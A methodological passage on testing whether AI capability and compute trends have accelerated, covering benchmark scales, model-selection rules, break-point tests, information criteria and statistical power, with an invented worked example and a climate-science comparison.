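| Scale | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 (to August 2025) | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 (to November 2025) |
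|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, minutes | 10 | 105 | 508 |
| Log time horizon, doublings | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Average task score, percentage points | 9 | 19 | 17 |
| Logit of average task score | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| ECI, points | 3.3 | 17.7 | −0.2 |

Progress sped up from the first interval to the second on every scale, by a factor ranging from 1.8 for the log horizon to 10 for the horizon in minutes. Whether it sped up again in the last interval depends on the scale. Progress sped up on the log horizon, held steady on the logit, slowed slightly on the average score and stopped on the ECI.

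Three months is too short to establish a trend. Rounding could account for the small drop in the average score, the interval for Opus 4.5's horizon is very wide, and the ECI draws on other benchmarks. But the first four rows all come from the same task results, so an analyst who chose the scale after seeing those results could report a trend of almost any shape.

### Compute has a natural unit and capability does not

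Training compute largely avoids this problem, because zero FLOP means no arithmetic and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is twice 10²⁵. A logarithmic axis suits the question because the slope of the trend is the growth rate the forecaster wants to know. However, Epoch AI inferred the compute of some models, including Claude 3 Opus, from benchmark scores, so those estimates can't serve as independent evidence of how compute relates to capability.

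In *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) argues that there is no good scale for the vertical axis of a capability graph. A claim about acceleration compares the sizes of improvements, so it needs an interval scale, where each unit is the same amount of improvement everywhere, just as each degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature. Benchmarks reliably give only a ranking. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but not necessarily 50% better.

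The ECI's apparently equal intervals come from the logistic curve in its formula. On that curve, a rise from 70% to 95% on a benchmark counts for 1.9 times as much capability as a rise from 50% to 75%, whereas the two rises count the same on a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues found that the two shapes fit about equally well (R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the clipped line), so we can't tell from the scores which intervals are right.

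Lewis considers this the smaller difficulty, because replacing one curve with another on every benchmark would not change the broad trend. He mainly objects to the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should. If harder benchmarks can have differently shaped curves, any increasing transformation of C can fit the scores as well as C itself, so the same scores can be described as showing either steady or accelerating progress. Lewis therefore rejects even Epoch's claim that a change in the ECI's slope indicates faster or slower progress.

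The time horizon does have a natural unit, but Lewis suspects that its exponential growth reflects people more than AI. The time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability, so a steady gain in a model's ability would appear as exponential growth in human time. On METR's tasks, each extra 6 percentage points of average score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Lewis also points out that on METR's newer tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has 719, so if minutes measured capability, that single update would exceed all earlier progress in AI. This is a good argument against a linear axis in minutes. It doesn't count against the logarithmic axis that trend tests use, though it does show that the choice of axis is a convention.

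### A shared kink in 2024

The ECI and the time horizon both appear to speed up in 2024. Each seems to corroborate the other, but Lewis suggests that both scales may have a kink in the same place. METR's suite combines very short software steps with longer tasks. If success on the longer tasks responds more sharply to ability, models that improve at a constant rate will appear to speed up as they move from the short steps to the longer tasks. Many of the ECI's benchmarks date from 2024 or later. These lean toward mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, also arrived in 2024 and were good at these same skills.

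Lewis calls this story far from conclusive. Steeper benchmarks would not bend the ECI by themselves, because the fit estimates a slope for each one. The bend would have to come from a change in what the benchmarks test, or from curves of different shapes. Still, moving from one set of tests to another can distort the scale and make a steady trend appear to break sharply, so the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems.

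### What refitting could show

One reader asked Lewis which test would decide the matter, and proposed three. The first is to refit the ECI with other link functions (the curves that turn capability into a score) and see whether the speed-up remains. The second is to score each model only on benchmarks released before it. The third is to let a benchmark's slope in the fit depend on whether the benchmark came out before or after the model.

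Lewis expects the speed-up to survive a change of link function and to weaken only mildly if only older benchmarks are used. He would therefore treat its survival as little support for the bend, and its failure to survive as strong evidence against it. He seems right about the link function, since a new curve applied to every benchmark keeps the shared shape that he objects to. Restricting the benchmarks is a stronger test, because nobody can design a benchmark around a model that doesn't exist yet. Its drawback, as with any frozen set of benchmarks, is saturation at the frontier.

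Lewis's best suggestion is to simulate the problem. An analyst generates scores from steady progress, warps the benchmarks' curves by various amounts, and records how much warping it takes to produce a false bend of the observed size. If slight warping is enough, the bend is weak evidence of acceleration. The objection is much weaker if the warping has to be far larger than any visible in the real scores. Lewis also concedes that important capabilities may depend more on reasoning at higher levels, in which case benchmarks that tilt toward reasoning are measuring the right thing.

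Vaintrob's earlier post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticises the habit of looking for speed-ups and inflection points in benchmark plots. Vaintrob recommends tracking milestones directly, along with quantities such as AI usage, investment and what people will pay. Most of these have real units, but they respond late. This criticism has only a modest effect on a test of the ECI or the time horizon. The analyst can still find out whether the trend in that measure curved, on a scale chosen beforehand, but needs a separate argument to say anything about capability in general.

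### Which models count

A series of all notable models tracks the typical release, so it also depends on which models developers choose to release. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with an ECI of 150.0, GPT-5 mini with 144.2 and GPT-5 nano with 139.8. Their average is more than 5 points below GPT-5's own score. If developers began to release more small versions, the average would rise more slowly while the frontier kept improving at the same rate.

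Frontier rules avoid this. A running top ten keeps every model that ranked among the ten best at its release, or among the ten largest if the series measures compute. A record-setter rule keeps only models that beat everything before them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the record-setter rule as the default in earlier Epoch and METR analyses. It also tries a series of named releases, which are the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.

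Different rules for choosing models can give different growth rates, even for one company over a few months. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 and GPT-5.5, released 133 days later, scored 158.7, a rate of 15 points a year. The more expensive Pro versions came out on the same two days and scored 155.1 and 161.7, a rate of 18 points a year. The record-setter series contains the Pro versions, while a series of flagships without variants would contain the standard ones. With error bars of a few points on each score, the gap between 15 and 18 could easily be noise, but it would still affect the fit.

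A record-setter series is a running maximum, so it favours models whose scores happen to be too high. If two models are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the higher score exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard deviations on average. With ten such models, the excess is 1.54. For recent models with a standard error of about 1 ECI point, going from two models to ten would raise the frontier by about a point without any progress. An overestimated record also keeps the next few models out of the series, which flattens the line for a while and makes the following stretch look steeper.

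### When more releases look like faster progress

If a scale used only a model's rank among all models, a developer could double the apparent pace of progress by releasing one improvement in two instalments. Splitting a release distorts a capability score less, but release frequency still matters if the analyst records the best available score each day and carries it forward until a model beats it.

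Suppose the best model that developers could release improves by 1 point a month. If they release every six months, the recorded frontier falls up to 6 points behind before each release and averages 3 points behind. If they release every month, it averages half a point behind. Switching from six-monthly to monthly releases between one year and the next therefore adds 2.5 points to the second year's average. That average is then 14.5 points above the first year's instead of 12, an apparent acceleration of 21% caused entirely by the change in release schedule.

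Epoch AI corrects for this by daily interpolation, which draws a straight line from each record to the next and takes a value for each day. In the example, both schedules then lie on the same line and the false acceleration disappears. Daily values also keep periods with many releases from dominating the fit. In the 17-record series behind Epoch's earlier analysis, 6 records fall in the 28 months before the estimated break in April 2024 and 11 in the 19 months after it, so a fit that weights each release equally gives the later period far more weight per month. Epoch ran its analysis on record-setters, named releases, carried-forward daily values and interpolated daily values, and reports that its main conclusions held in all four.

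Interpolation cannot fill the gap after the latest record until the next record arrives, so the most recent weeks are always missing. It also turns a handful of releases into hundreds of daily values that contain no new information. If a test treated those values as independent observations, almost any small deviation from the trend would look highly significant.

### Start dates, outliers and revised scores

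The choice of start date can change the measured size of a bend several-fold. The table uses Epoch AI's frontier scores and draws a line from each of three possible first models to GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 127.3 in April 2024. It then divides Epoch's later slope of 15.5 points a year by the slope of each line.

| First model | ECI | Slope to April 2024, points a year | Later slope divided by it |
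|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 104.0 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 118.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 1.4 | 11 |

These two-point slopes are crude, and a full refit would also move the break date. Epoch says that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions, and an acceleration appears from every starting point here, but its size depends on the starting point. GPT-4 was so far ahead of its time that a series beginning with it shows almost no progress for the first year, which makes the later acceleration look larger. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 114.6 to 132.7.

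Ho and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem. Their main analysis starts in 2023 because earlier scores are sparse. When they added the earlier data, the overall slope fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, and the apparent acceleration in 2024 shrank from a factor of 1.95 to about 1.7.

The analyst should also start the running maximum before the period used in the fit, because its first entries are records only because there are few earlier scores to beat. If Epoch's series began on 1 January 2023, the first record would be LLaMA-65B at 109.0, even though GPT-3.5 had scored well above that a year earlier. GPT-4 would beat LLaMA-65B by almost 17 points eighteen days later.

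Scores also change after publication. Epoch AI's data to December 2025 list only one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.3. That score was a record, so the frontier series excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0 in June. The September 2026 edition lists two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore becomes a record, and the May Gemini drops out of the series. This correction affects the series within two months of the estimated break. GPT-5.2 also moved from 2 points behind Gemini 3 Pro to slightly ahead of it.

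Some score revisions follow from sensible rules. Epoch AI rescales benchmarks with known errors so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%, and where a model has results on both the old and the corrected version of FrontierMath, it uses only the corrected one. It also takes the best result across a model's settings, so a later run with more thinking effort can raise an old score. New models have the fewest results, so their scores can change the most, and they come at the end of the trend line, where a change affects the slope most. With six equally spaced models over a year, adding 2 points to the last model's score raises the fitted slope by 1.4 points a year, while adding 2 points to the fourth model's score raises it by 0.3.

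### What to publish beforehand

An analyst who publishes these choices before fitting anything gives readers a way to tell a finding from a lucky combination:

- the vertical scale, the reason for it, and one rival scale on which to repeat the test
- the rule for including models, with its treatment of variants, ties and unreleased models
- whether the fit uses one value per release or one per day, and how it fills the gaps
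- the start and end dates, justified without reference to the shape of the series, and the lead-in for any running maximum
- the definition of an outlier, with a promise to report results with and without them
- the dated edition of the scores, saved in full, and a date for repeating the test on revised scores

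## Fit a straight line and its rivals, and compare them

After recording the scale, the models and the period, the analyst fits each candidate by finding the coefficients that minimise the squared error, the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the curve and the data. A bent curve includes the straight line as a special case or can closely approximate it, so its extra coefficients nearly always reduce the error, even when the underlying trend is straight. The analyst has to check whether the reduction is larger than noise alone would produce.

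### The candidate curves

In these formulas, t is time in years and y is the plotted value, such as an ECI score or the base-ten logarithm of training compute.

| Curve | Formula | Coefficients | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | 2 | The slope is always b |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 | The slope is b at t = 0 and rises by 2c a year |
| Hinge | a + bt + d·max(0, t − τ) | 4, or 3 if τ is known | The slope is b before date τ and b + d after it |
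| Jump with a new slope | the hinge, plus j after τ | 5, or 4 if τ is known | The series also steps up by j at τ |
| Hyperbola | a + k/(T − t) | 3 | The slope is k/(T − t)² and becomes infinite at date T |
| S-curve | a + K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | 4 | The slope peaks at rK/4 on date m, and the total rise is K |

If y is the base-10 logarithm of compute, a slope of s means that compute grows by a factor of 10^s a year. A starting slope of 0.65 is 4.5-fold growth a year. A quadratic with c = 0.05 raises the slope to 0.75 after a year, which is 5.6-fold growth. A hinge with d = 0.3 instead raises the slope from 0.65 to 0.95, which is 8.9-fold growth, and keeps it there. A jump of j = 0.3 doubles compute once.

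"Hyperbolic" can describe two curves. On the curve in the table, the slope quadruples each time the remaining time to T halves. The feedback equation g = c · A^(λ−β), with λ above β, produces a gentler curve in which the slope of log A only doubles. With λ − β = 0.2 and present growth of 4.5-fold a year, this gentler curve becomes infinite in 3.3 years. No real quantity can become infinite, so the fitted T is best read as a measure of how sharply the series is bending.

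An S-curve in y bends upward until its midpoint and downward afterward. Data from before the midpoint constrain the ceiling only weakly, so an S-curve and a quadratic may fit equally well and make opposite long-range forecasts.

Epoch AI's 2026 comparison used eight candidates, including a power law, an exponential and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch required c to be zero or positive in the quadratic. With that constraint, the quadratic can bend only upward, so a slowing series will look straight.

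### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer releases a model every six months, and the ten models score 100, 109, 110, 118, 121, 124, 128, 137, 142 and 151 on a capability index. To fit the hinge, the analyst tries a break at each release from the second to the ninth and keeps the one that gives the smallest squared error, which is the seventh release, at year 3.

| | Straight line | Quadratic | Hinge |
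|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | 100.6 + 10.4t | 102.6 + 7.5t + 0.65t² | 102.3 + 8.9t + 5.2·max(0, t − 3) |
| Slope, points a year | 10.4 | 7.5, rising to 13.3 | 8.9, then 14.2 |
| Squared error | 49.2 | 35.2 | 22.1 |
| BIC | 20.5 | 19.5 | 17.1 |
| Small-sample AIC | 25.9 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| Typical forecast error, points | 3.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

The best curve differs across the last three rows, although the hinge would look like a clear acceleration on most plots. The hinge's squared error is 55% lower than the line's, and its implied slope ratio is 1.6.

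### Tests for curvature and for a known break

The simplest test computes t, the quadratic coefficient c divided by its standard error (the typical size of its estimation error). In the example, c is 0.65 and its standard error is 0.39, so t = 1.67. With seven degrees of freedom (ten observations minus three coefficients), noise around a straight line would produce a t at least this far from zero about 14% of the time, so the test does not reject the straight line.

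This test suits gradual curvature. It can miss a late break because the quadratic spreads the change of slope over the whole period. A single high score at the end can also make the whole trend appear to curve upward.

If the analyst has a break date from outside the data, such as the start condition in a forecast, the Chow test applies. It compares the squared error of the straight line, S₀, with that of the broken one, S₁:

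F = [(S₀ − S₁)/q] / [S₁/(n − p)]

Here n is the number of observations, p is the number of coefficients in the broken model, and q is how many of these are not in the straight-line model. For a hinge at a known date, q is 1 and p is 3. A forecaster who had named year 3 in advance would get F = 8.6 (p-value 0.022), above the 5% threshold of 5.59.

Chow's full version lets both the level and the slope change, so q is 2 and p is 4. Fitting separate lines to the first seven and the last three releases barely reduces the squared error further, but F falls to 3.7 and the p-value rises to 0.09. Here, allowing for a jump only reduces the test's power. If the series had jumped, the hinge would have been the wrong choice, which is another reason to decide what shape to expect before running the test.

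The F-test also assumes equal noise on both sides of the break. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a lecture for economists, recommends a Wald test, which can estimate the noise in each segment separately. But with only three releases after the break, the noise estimate for that segment would be nearly useless.

### When the data choose the break date

The p-value of 0.022 is valid only if the date was known in advance, but the analyst tried eight dates and kept the best. The tests overlap heavily, so multiplying the p-value by eight would overcorrect.

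The usual theory fails here because a straight line has no break date. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how the largest F over all allowed dates, called sup-F, behaves when the date exists only under the alternative hypothesis. Andrews (2003), a correction published under the same title, gives a 5% threshold of 8.68 for one changing coefficient if the break may fall anywhere in the middle 70% of the sample, compared with 3.84 for a known date in a large sample. Widening the search to the middle 90% raises the threshold to 9.71.

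These thresholds are still wrong for a trend, because they assume that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the sample, and time keeps rising. The standard table's 8.68 is therefore the wrong threshold for a test of log compute against time. *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors* (Kurozumi, 2012) shows that the correct thresholds depend on the explanatory variables and calculates them for a linear trend.

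Davies took a different approach to the same problem in 1977, then extended it to two-phase regression in 1987 and to linear models with unknown noise in 2002 (*Abstracts of papers*). The last version suits short series. According to R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope*, the software runs an ordinary test at each of several dates, picks the best result and corrects its p-value for the search. The corrected value is an upper bound, so the test is slightly conservative.

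For a hinge, the bound can take this form:

p ≤ p₀ + (L/π)(1 − r²)^((ν − 1)/2)

Here p₀ is the uncorrected p-value, r² is the share of the line's squared error that the best hinge removes, and ν is the degrees of freedom for a known break. L measures how much the hinge changes shape as its date moves across the allowed range. It is the sum of the angles, in radians, between hinges at neighbouring dates after removing the part of each that a straight line can reproduce. For ten evenly spaced releases and the eight allowed dates, L is about 3.0. With r² = 0.55 and ν = 7, the bound is 0.022 + 0.087, or 0.11, so the apparent acceleration is no longer significant.

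Searching only the six dates from the third release to the eighth would lower L to 1.9 and the bound to 0.08. A narrower range makes the test more sensitive, but only if the analyst chose it before seeing the data.

Simulation is more flexible than either correction. The analyst takes the fitted straight line, adds random noise of the size seen in the residuals, repeats the whole search and records the largest F. After a few thousand rounds, the corrected p-value is the share of rounds in which the largest F exceeds the observed one. In Hansen's example, a forecasting equation for US economic growth, the large-sample theory gave a p-value of 0.008 for a break, but a similar simulation, which kept the explanatory variables fixed, gave 0.106. He warns that the standard search finds far too many breaks in small samples.

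Searches are weak at the end of a series, where forecasters most want an answer. Hansen describes another test by Andrews for this case. It compares the long-run fit's error on the last few observations with the errors in earlier windows of the same length. If the latest error is larger than nearly all the earlier ones, the recent data are unusual. With 30 earlier observations and windows of five, there are only 26 comparisons, so the p-value moves in steps of about 0.04.

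Finding a break is also easier than dating it. Hansen plots the squared error against the candidate date. A sharp minimum suggests a definite break, and a shallow one suggests a weak break or none. In his growth example, the 90% interval for the date was three years long with one method and thirty with another.

### BIC, AIC and evidence ratios

Significance tests compare one bent curve with a straight line. Information criteria can rank all the candidates at once by charging each a penalty for its coefficients. With S as the squared error and k as the number of coefficients, the two common ones are:

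BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln(n)

AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2k

Lower AIC and BIC values are better, and only the differences between models matter. AIC is designed to select a model that predicts well, while BIC is designed to find the correct model and penalises each coefficient more heavily once there are eight or more observations. A break date chosen by searching the data counts as a coefficient. Leaving it out of the count would lower the hinge model's BIC in the example from 17.1 to 14.8.

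The evidence ratio between two models is roughly exp(difference/2), where the difference is in their BIC scores. It approximates how much better one model predicts the data than the other. A difference of 2 gives a ratio of 2.7, and a difference of 6 gives 20. In the example, the hinge's BIC is better than the line's by 3.4, which gives a ratio of 5.5. If the approximation is good, someone who started with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a straight trend should now slightly favour the hinge, at about 1.4 to 1.

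With ten observations, BIC prefers the quadratic to the line whenever the t-statistic on the squared term exceeds 1.35 in absolute value, and noise around a straight trend causes that 22% of the time. With 100 observations, the required t is 2.14 and the rate falls to 3.5%. For the searched hinge, the bound above allows a false preference in as many as 32% of straight ten-point series. An analyst who reports "BIC prefers a break" from a short series may be using a much looser standard than the usual 5%.

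AIC has a well-known correction for small samples. If K counts the coefficients plus one for the size of the noise, the corrected score is

n·ln(S/n) + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

The last term is 4 for the line, 8 for the quadratic and 15 for the hinge, and it reverses the ranking. Corrected AIC is 7 points better for the line than for the hinge, a ratio of 33 to 1, while BIC gives a ratio of 5.5 to 1 in favor of the hinge. The correction is only approximate when the break is found by searching, so the 33 is no more reliable than the 5.5. When two reasonable penalties disagree this strongly, there are too few data points to choose between the curves. The searched test, which gave 0.11, is the safer guide because it estimates the false-alarm rate directly.

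Both criteria also assume that the n observations are independent, which daily interpolated values are not. Four and a half years of daily values would give n = 1,643. A curve that reduced the squared error by 1% would then improve the fit term of BIC by 16.5 points, while the penalty for its extra coefficient would be only 7.4.

### Bootstrap preference rates

An analyst can check how much a BIC ranking depends on particular AI models by sampling the models at random with replacement, refitting every curve to each sample and counting how often each curve ranks first. Epoch AI drew 1,000 such samples in its 2024 analysis of training compute.

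Resampling makes complicated curves look better than they are, so the percentage of resamples in which a bend wins is not the probability that the bend is real. A resample of ten releases contains only about 6.5 different ones, and the criterion counts repeats as independent evidence. In Epoch's data on notable models, BIC favoured steady exponential growth over a change of slope by 6 points, yet the change of slope won in 42% of resamples. The simulation from a straight line is more useful because it estimates how often a straight trend would give a bend at least as large as the one observed.

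Preference rates are useful for detecting fragile results. In the ten-release example, leaving out the last release reverses the BIC ranking. The best hinge for the first nine is still at year 3, but the straight line now has the better BIC by 1.3 points.

### Forecasting later models

Cross-validation fits a curve to part of the data and scores it on the rest. The ordinary version splits the releases into random groups, often ten, and leaves each group out of the fit in turn. Most of the omitted releases fall between releases used in the fit, so a curve scores well if it fills gaps well. A hyperbola and a quadratic can score equally well and still give very different forecasts beyond the last observation. Ordinary cross-validation can still expose some overfitting. In Epoch AI's analysis of Google DeepMind's largest models, a trend with a break and a jump had a better BIC than a steady trend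 but not a better cross-validation score, so Epoch kept the steady trend.

Expanding-window cross-validation is closer to what a forecaster does. The analyst fits each curve to the earliest releases, predicts later ones, adds the next release to the fit and repeats. In its 2026 comparison, Epoch AI started with enough data to give each curve at least four or five observations. It scored predictions of the next release and of all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month window as its main measure beforehand.

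In the invented series, an analyst who starts with six releases gets four one-step forecasts. The root-mean-square error, which measures the typical miss but gives large misses extra weight, is 3.6 points for the line, 4.3 for the quadratic and 2.9 for the hinge. The hinge seems to forecast best, but in the first two forecasts the best-fitting hinge showed a slowdown after the second release, the opposite of the acceleration in the full series. Dropping only the final forecast puts the line ahead of the hinge, with errors of 2.7 and 3.2.

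Epoch checked for this weakness by leaving out each release in turn, or each 10% block of daily values. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. That seems right, because successive forecasts share most of their training data and often miss in the same direction.

Expanding-window tests can also miss a late change in slope. No curve in the table can predict a break before it happens, and if the break comes late, most forecasts come from windows that end before it. The straight line may therefore score best only because the break was too recent for the hinge to improve many forecasts.

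### Dependence between successive records

The calculations so far assume that each release deviates from the trend independently of the others, which is often false for AI models. Consecutive models may share a base model, training data or a key technique, so if one is ahead of the trend, the next is likely to be ahead too. Evaluators also run neighbouring models on the same benchmarks and repeat the same measurement errors. The record-setter rule also makes the deviations dependent, because each record has to beat the last.

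When successive errors are positively correlated, several scores in a row can lie above the trend by chance, which can look like a bend. If the correlation between neighboring errors is ρ and decays geometrically with distance, the true variance of a slope in a long series is about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the usual estimate. For ρ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so standard errors should be 1.7 times as large, and a t of 2.5 falls to 1.4. Economists use standard errors that allow for such correlation, but these need far more than ten observations to work well. Hansen's simulation also requires uncorrelated errors.

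In the extreme case, the series has no fixed trend to return to. Each release adds a random amount to the last, so a lucky advance raises every later score. Such a series, called a random walk with drift, can move away from a straight line for years with no change in its average rate. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function of a Dynamic Time Series* (Vogelsang, 1997) extends tests for a break to trends with errors this persistent. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends as one of the field's three major innovations of the previous fifteen years.

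If the invented series is a random walk, the analyst should compare the steps between releases. The six steps up to year 3 average 4.7 points, and the three after it average 7.7. The steps vary so much that this difference has a p-value of 0.19 (t = 1.45), even if the date of the change was known in advance. The same change of slope had a p-value of 0.022 when the errors around the trend were assumed to be independent. The early steps of 9, 1, 8 and 3 look more like independent errors than a random walk, because a score that is too high makes the step before it too large and the step after it too small. Nine steps are too few to decide between the two models, so the analyst should report both results.

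### Unequal errors

Ordinary least squares treats every data point as equally reliable. But compute estimates vary widely in precision, and the least certain capability scores usually belong to the newest models, which also have the most influence on the slope.

In the hinge fit to ten releases, the last score determines 67% of its own fitted value, compared with 35% in the straight-line fit. If that score is much noisier than the others, the usual standard error formula averages its noise over the whole series and understates the uncertainty in the late slope.

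The remedy is to weight each score by 1/(s² + v²), where s is its standard error and v is the scatter of models' true capabilities around the trend. With v = 2, a score with a standard error of 1 gets 2.6 times the weight of a score with a standard error of 3. Without v, it would get 9 times the weight, and a few well-measured models would dominate the fit. However, giving less weight to the latest models makes a recent bend harder to detect.

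Epoch AI fitted its eight curves without weights. An analyst can do the same and still account for unequal and correlated errors by simulating series from a straight line, giving each simulated release the measurement error of the real one and making successive residuals as correlated as the data allow. If a bend as large as the observed one is still rare among thousands of these series, neither unequal errors nor correlation of that strength is likely to explain it.

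## Work out how large a bend the data could have revealed

Simulating series from a straight line shows how often noise alone produces a bend. An analyst also needs to know how often a test would miss a real bend, which depends on the size of the bend, the scatter around the trend, the number of models and the time since the slope changed. This calculation needs only a rough figure for the scatter, so the analyst can do it before testing for a bend, and may find that the test isn't worth running.

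### The standard error of a change of slope

Suppose n models are evenly spaced over T years, and their values scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of σ. The slope may change at a known date, a fraction p of the way through the period. If the analyst fits a hinge at that date, the standard error of the estimated change of slope is

SE = σ√3 / (T · √n · (p(1 − p))^1.5)

The derivation rescales time so that the period runs from 0 to 1. The hinge term is then zero until the break at p and rises in a straight line after it. A straight line can match much of that shape, so only the part it can't match provides information about the bend. Subtracting the best-fitting line leaves a shallow V with its point at the break, and the average of its squared height is p³(1 − p)³/3. Converting back to years multiplies the height by T, so the squared heights over n models add up to nT²p³(1 −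 p)³/3. In a least-squares fit, the variance of the coefficient is σ² divided by this sum, and the square root of that variance is the standard error above.

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. About 80% of estimates are higher than a point 0.84 standard errors below the true value. A true bend of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors therefore has an 80% chance of producing a significant estimate, which is the usual target for power.

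### Fifty models over six years

The table shows the smallest change in slope that the test would detect 80% of the time. The figures come from an illustrative calculation, not a published result. The calculation assumes 50 frontier models released over six years, training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year (0.65 orders of magnitude), and a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 3.

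| Time since the break | Standard error | Smallest detectable change, orders of magnitude a year | Yearly growth after the break | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.16 | 0.46 | 13-fold | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 0.19 | 0.55 | 16-fold | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 1.10 | 57-fold | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 0.97 | 2.71 | 2,300-fold | 5.1 |

For the test to reliably detect a change in slope halfway through the period, growth would have to jump from 4.5-fold to about 13-fold a year. If the slope changed a year before the end, growth would have to reach 57-fold a year. The test has a 98% chance of detecting a doubling of the slope, to about 20-fold growth a year, in the middle of the period, but only a 38% chance if the doubling comes a year before the end.

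These requirements are high because the analyst doesn't know the old trend for certain, and a steeper straight line fits the bent series quite well. If the slope doubles at year 3, compute is almost two orders of magnitude above the old trend by year 6, but the steeper line typically misses the bent series by only 0.28 orders of magnitude, about half the scatter of the individual models. If the slope doubles at year 5, the typical miss is 0.12.

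The same formula looks simpler in terms of time. With m models a year, u years of data before the break and w years after it,

SE = σ√(3/m) · (1/u + 1/w)^1.5

The smallest detectable change depends mostly on the shorter of the two periods. With one year of data after the break and five before it, extending the earlier record indefinitely would lower the smallest detectable change only from 1.10 to 0.84. One more year of data after the break would lower it to 0.49. A forecaster who wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubled slope in this series has to wait about nineteen months after the change.

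Halving the scatter helps as much as quadrupling the number of models. Pooling several series can also help if they share a bend. *Assessing Health Care Interventions via an Interrupted Time Series Model* (2018) simulated tests for a change of slope at an unknown date and found that analysing several hospital units together gave higher power. An analyst could pool series from several AI developers, but would gain less if the same benchmark errors or hardware shortages affect all of them.

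### The cost of an unknown date and dependent errors

The formula assumes a known break date and independent errors, so the table is optimistic. If the analyst searches every date from year 1 to year 5, the Davies correction raises the significance threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.5. The smallest detectable bend then grows by about a fifth, to 0.55 orders of magnitude a year for a break in the middle of the data and 1.3 for a break one year before the end.

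When the date of a bend is unknown, a test can lose less power by averaging the hinge over many possible dates instead of picking the best one. D'Angelo (2024) describes such a test in *Testing for a general changepoint in psychometric studies*. In D'Angelo's example, 100 points have a scatter of 0.1, and the slope changes by 0.5 at 60% of the way through a period of length 1. The test has 75% power at the 1% level (74% in a simulation), compared with 79% from the known-date formula, so not knowing the date reduces power only slightly when the break is near the middle. D'Angelo notes that power falls as the break moves toward either end.

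Dependent errors can make a bend even harder to detect. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors, combined with the search for the date, roughly doubles every detectable change in the table. To be detectable, a mid-period break must then raise compute growth to about 40-fold a year, and a break one year before the end must raise it to nearly 900-fold.

Standard errors that allow for dependence don't fully solve the problem. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) applied them to 56 years of monthly temperatures, then checked the threshold on simulated series with no acceleration. The estimated acceleration had to exceed 2.5 to 2.6 standard errors, rather than the usual 1.96, to keep false positives at 5%. Few AI series have even a tenth as many observations as that temperature series.

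### How climate scientists reported a null

Climate scientists have faced almost the same question, and *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) reports a negative result unusually well. The study looked for a change in the rate of warming after the 1970s. In one major temperature record, the most likely break was in 2012, when the rate rose from 0.019°C to 0.029°C a year. This 53% increase was not statistically significant. Given the year-to-year noise and the unknown date of any break, the new rate would have had to be at least 0.039°C a year to be significant, an increase of more than 100%.

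They then calculated the required increase for other dates. With data to 2024, an acceleration that began in 1990 had to be at least 67% to be detectable, and one that began in 2015 had to be at least 133%. For an acceleration that began in 2010, the threshold was 84% in 2024 but would fall to 58% by 2030 and 39% by 2040. The null result therefore rules out little about the most recent years. These figures are thresholds for significance, so a true acceleration of exactly that size would still go undetected about half the time, and an 80% chance of detection would require a larger one.

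Foster and Rahmstorf later found an acceleration with over 98% confidence in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*. They first reduced the scatter by removing the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* reports that Beaulieu had used the same statistical method without removing these influences. The later analysis also included the exceptionally warm 2024, so reduced noise may not account for the whole difference. Either way, Beaulieu's group had not shown that warming was steady, as readers could tell from its published thresholds.

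An analyst of AI trends could reduce noise in a similar way, for example by adjusting for model size class or the thinking time each evaluation allowed. The analyst has to choose these adjustments before seeing how they affect the bend. Some adjustments would also remove the effect under study. For instance, adjusting capability scores for training compute turns a test of overall progress into a test of progress at a given level of compute.

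### Equivalence testing

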